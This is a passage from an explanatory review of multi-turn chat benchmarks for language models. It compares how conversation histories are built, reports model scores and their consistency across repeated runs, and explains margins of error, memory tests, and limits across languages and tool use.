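As the MT-Eval results described earlier suggest, a model's early mistakes can harm its later answers. Whether a benchmark captures this depends on where the history comes from:

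| Kind of history | Assistant's replies | User's messages | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Prepared in advance | Prepared in advance | The model never faces the results of its own mistakes |
| Self-written | The tested model | Prepared in advance | A user message may not fit the reply before it |
| Simulated user | The tested model | Another model, during the conversation | The simulated user may not act like a person |

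The best comparison for recent models is the Hy-MultiTurn experiment with GPT-5.5's replies described earlier, in which Ye and colleagues tested 17 configurations on three of their six failure types. The average weighted scores were:

| Failure type | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No substantive replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint memory | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Constraint synthesis | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
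| Action suppression | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

(The paper also gives an overall average of 68.0% for GPT-5.5's replies, but these three figures average 61.5%.)

The most interesting result is on constraint synthesis, where the model has to use the latest value of everything the user has revised. Models did as well when their earlier replies were removed as when those replies were replaced with GPT-5.5's, so the improvement came from removing their own replies rather than from the quality of the replacements. Ye and colleagues think that a model's intermediate summaries preserve old dates and budgets, which then compete with the new ones.

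The choice of history also affects the measured gap between models. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.5 with reasoning by 42.5 points on constraint synthesis when each model's history contained its own replies, but by 12.7 points when the history contained GPT-5.5's replies. A benchmark with a fixed history could therefore understate how far Kimi K2.5 would trail GPT-5.5 in deployment. A fixed history can also lower a model's score, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 78.6% on constraint memory with its own replies and 66.3% with GPT-5.5's. These figures come from one run and one judge, so the results for individual models are less certain than the averages.

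*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed history to test only whether a preceding conversation changes the quality of a model's answer. Each conversation has up to eight user messages on related subjects, with earlier replies by an old version of GPT-4, and the final request makes sense alone. A judge model compares the tested model's answer in the conversation with its answer to the same request without the conversation. A win rate of 50% for the in-conversation answers means the conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat's win rate was 40.2% and GPT-5.2's was 47.6%, so the conversation tended to make answers slightly worse even though the models didn't need to remember anything from it. Of the ten models, only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, with 53.2%.

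When Graf and colleagues used a weaker model for the earlier replies, scores changed, but the models mostly kept the same ranking. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is better, though the ranking may not hold for tasks like constraint synthesis, where a mistake in an earlier reply can lead directly to a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues don't specify who wrote the earlier replies in their NTM tests, but the token counts discussed earlier suggest that the model under test did. That would also explain why, with the full history, GPT-4.1's average context was 15% larger than Llama's in ten-turn conversations but 42% larger in 25-turn conversations. If both models had received the same text, the percentage gap should have stayed about the same, because a model divides text into tokens in the same way at any length.

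If so, NTM scores reflect the effect of a model's own mistakes, which is closer to real use. But the user's messages come from conversations researchers wrote, in which the assistant gave different replies. For example, the user might ask for a change to "the second itinerary", which was a quiet beach holiday in the original conversation but a diving trip in the tested model's version. The checkpoints would still score the model's reply against the beach holiday.

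### Repeated runs

Ye and colleagues ran every model three times on the same tasks, which allows a direct look at consistency. Besides the average, they calculated a score that credits an item if the model passes it in at least one run and another that requires all three:

| Model | At least one run | Average | All three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 77.2% | 67.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.7% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
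| Kimi K3 | 85.1% | 74.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 73.3% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.5% | 70.8% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.5 has the best average score, but Grok 4.5 does better when an item has to be right every time. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 also switch order between the two measures. These reversals are small and could be chance. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 don't differ significantly even on the average. But the reversals illustrate why a company that cares about consistency might choose a different model from one that looks only at the leaderboard.

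The scores in this table are for individual items, and completely correct responses are much rarer. GPT-5.5's strict accuracy in a single run averages 41.1%. The share of tasks it gets fully right in all three runs can't be higher than that and is probably much lower.

Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs for NTM, so GPT-4.1, which scored 86.0%, could be like Model A, like Model B or somewhere in between.

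### How precise the average is

The 86.0% average has a margin of error that depends on how much checkpoints in the same conversation tend to pass or fail together, so researchers shouldn't treat all of NTM's checkpoints as independent.

Instead, they can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole conversations. They draw 405 conversations at random from the 405 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep all the checkpoints in each one. They calculate the pass rate, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

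A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. The 95% margin is about 1.96 × *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual conversations' pass rates and *n* is the number of conversations. Hu and colleagues don't report *s*, but if it is 0.25, the margin is 1.96 × 0.25 / √405, or 2.4 percentage points.

Assuming that *s* is 0.25 is reasonable for GPT-4.1. With three checkpoints per conversation and a pass rate of 86%, *s* would be about 0.20 if the checkpoints were independent, giving a margin of 2.0 points, and about 0.35 if they always passed or failed together, giving a margin of 3.4 points.

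When comparing two methods on the same conversations, *s* should be the standard deviation of the differences between their scores on each conversation. GPT-4.1's gain of 2.9 points from Context-Agent is just outside the margin if *s* is also 0.25 here, but within it if *s* is 0.35. Hu and colleagues could calculate *s* from the results they already have.

Results by length are less certain. If each of the four target lengths has about 100 conversations, the margin of error is 4.9 points for one length and about 7 points for the difference between two lengths. NTM could therefore detect a large drop between 10 and 25 turns, but not a gradual decline of a few points.

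Running the same 405 conversations more times would show how consistent a model is, but it would only partly shrink the margin of error, because some of the spread comes from differences in difficulty between conversations. Only more conversations can reduce that part, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Adding conversations would not correct for a badly worded checkpoint or a judge that is too lenient.

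### Errors before the last reply

Because NTM scores only the final task, it can miss errors in earlier turns. Suppose a model gives an acceptable reply in 98% of turns and its errors are independent. In 25-turn conversations, about 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵) would contain at least one bad reply, but only 2% of all conversations would end with one. For 95% of 25-turn conversations to be free of errors, the model would need to get 99.8% of turns right.

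Real errors tend to cluster, so more than 60% of the conversations would probably be clean.

How much the missed errors matter depends on what the user does in the meantime. A wrong reply about an unfinished plan may waste a minute of their time, but a correct summary in turn 15 comes too late for someone who booked flights after turn 9. The scoring by Laban and colleagues is even more lenient, because it ignores every wrong attempt before a right one. EvolIF scores every turn, although its patience rule ends conversations in which a model keeps failing. Scoring every turn takes more work, but a benchmark designer could reduce that work by checking only the replies a user is likely to act on.

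### Memory tests and much longer histories

As with the older benchmarks, turn counts give little idea of how much the model has to read:

| Test | Turns | Text in the history | What the model must produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in pieces | Usually three to five | Up to 8,000 tokens for most tasks, under 20,000 for all | A solution to one task |
| TurnWise | Up to 8 | Up to about 4,700 tokens | An answer to a self-contained request |
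| NTM | 10 to 27 | Perhaps 25,000 tokens by the end of GPT-4.1's longest conversations | A plan or program that combines several topics |
| LongMemEval-S | Many, over dozens of separate chats | Roughly 115,000 tokens | A short answer to a question |

LongMemEval, the memory test mentioned earlier in connection with ArborMem, has 500 questions about things a user told the assistant in past chats. Some require the model to combine information from several chats, work out when something happened, use the latest version of a fact or recognise that the user never mentioned what the question asks about.

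Good systems now get nearly all of these questions right. ContextStream, a vendor of memory software, reports 96.8% on LongMemEval-S with Claude Opus 5.5 answering from the chats its software retrieves. The company used about half of the questions to choose the set-up and scored 96.0% on the other half, which is the fairer figure. For 491 of the 500 questions, the software found every chat that contained part of the answer. The score measures the search and the model together, so it doesn't show how well Claude would do if it read the whole history itself.

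The memory test covers a lot that NTM does not, including separate chats, dates, missing information and several times as much text. But each of its questions indicates which fact to look for, while in NTM's tasks the model has to work out which facts matter. The user in a memory test also asks for an answer rather than a finished piece of work that must meet ten conditions at once.

Long-document tests have a similar limit. Ye and colleagues point out that RULER, BABILong and LongBench emphasise finding and reasoning about information in texts that don't change. When the state changes many times, even strong models can fail, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did on the logs of 2,048 operations described earlier.

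A model can answer questions about 115,000 tokens of old chats and still struggle with a maths problem split across four short messages. Neither the number of turns nor the number of tokens is a good measure of difficulty across tests. To study the effect of length, researchers have to vary it within one test and keep the task the same. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is harder still, because their data formats, model interfaces and evaluation procedures all differ, as Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniDial-EvalKit*.

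### Real users, other languages and tools

GPT-4.1's score on NTM is good evidence of how good its final answers are in prepared conversations on planning and coding, with reasoning turned off. Its lead over the other three models is far too large to be due to chance. The score is weaker evidence about other kinds of conversation.

Real users differ from prepared ones mainly in that they react to the model. They correct its mistakes, which helps it, but they also give up, forget what they said and ask for impossible things. A fixed list of user messages includes none of this. A simulated user can include some of it, but then the score also depends on how the researchers designed the simulation. The best check would be to compare the benchmark's ranking of models with their ranking on a sample of real conversations in which people pursued a task to the end.

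Many failures in real chats also have little to do with the length of the conversation. Ye and colleagues had a language model label 1,875 conversations from a pool that a filter had marked as likely to contain problems. The model found a substantive failure in 1,354 of them. In 47.5% of these, the main failure was one of the six types that Hy-MultiTurn tests. The others were mostly invented claims, broken tools, cut-off or missing answers, gaps in expert knowledge, and safety or refusal problems. An assistant could therefore score perfectly on Hy-MultiTurn and still have more than half of these failures.

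Results may not carry over to other languages either. Laban and colleagues tested only English, and Hy-MultiTurn is entirely in Chinese. Chinese speakers leave out the subject of a sentence more often than English speakers, so it may be harder to work out what a short question in Chinese refers to. Ye and colleagues expect memory and tracking of changes to depend less on the language, but they haven't tested this. A company that wants an assistant for Polish customers would need to test it on at least a small set of Polish conversations.

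Tools add another difficulty. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems both alone and at the end of a conversation in which the assistant had already searched a database. In one example, the user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset. The model chose correctly when it received only the question and the timetable, but in the conversation it recommended a train that arrived after sunset.

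The models did consistently worse in the conversations, even though the data were the same. Kartáč and colleagues attribute this mostly to the multi-turn format, with smaller effects from the assistant's assigned role and the need to use tools. Because the history was fixed, the models didn't have to recover from their own bad searches, which would probably have made the task harder.

An NTM score therefore can't show whether an assistant would book the right hotel. The assistant might write an accurate memorandum for Phuket after reserving a room in Chiang Mai in turn 10. To catch this error, a benchmark would have to check the reservations as well as the final reply, as VibeLifeBench does with orders and account balances.
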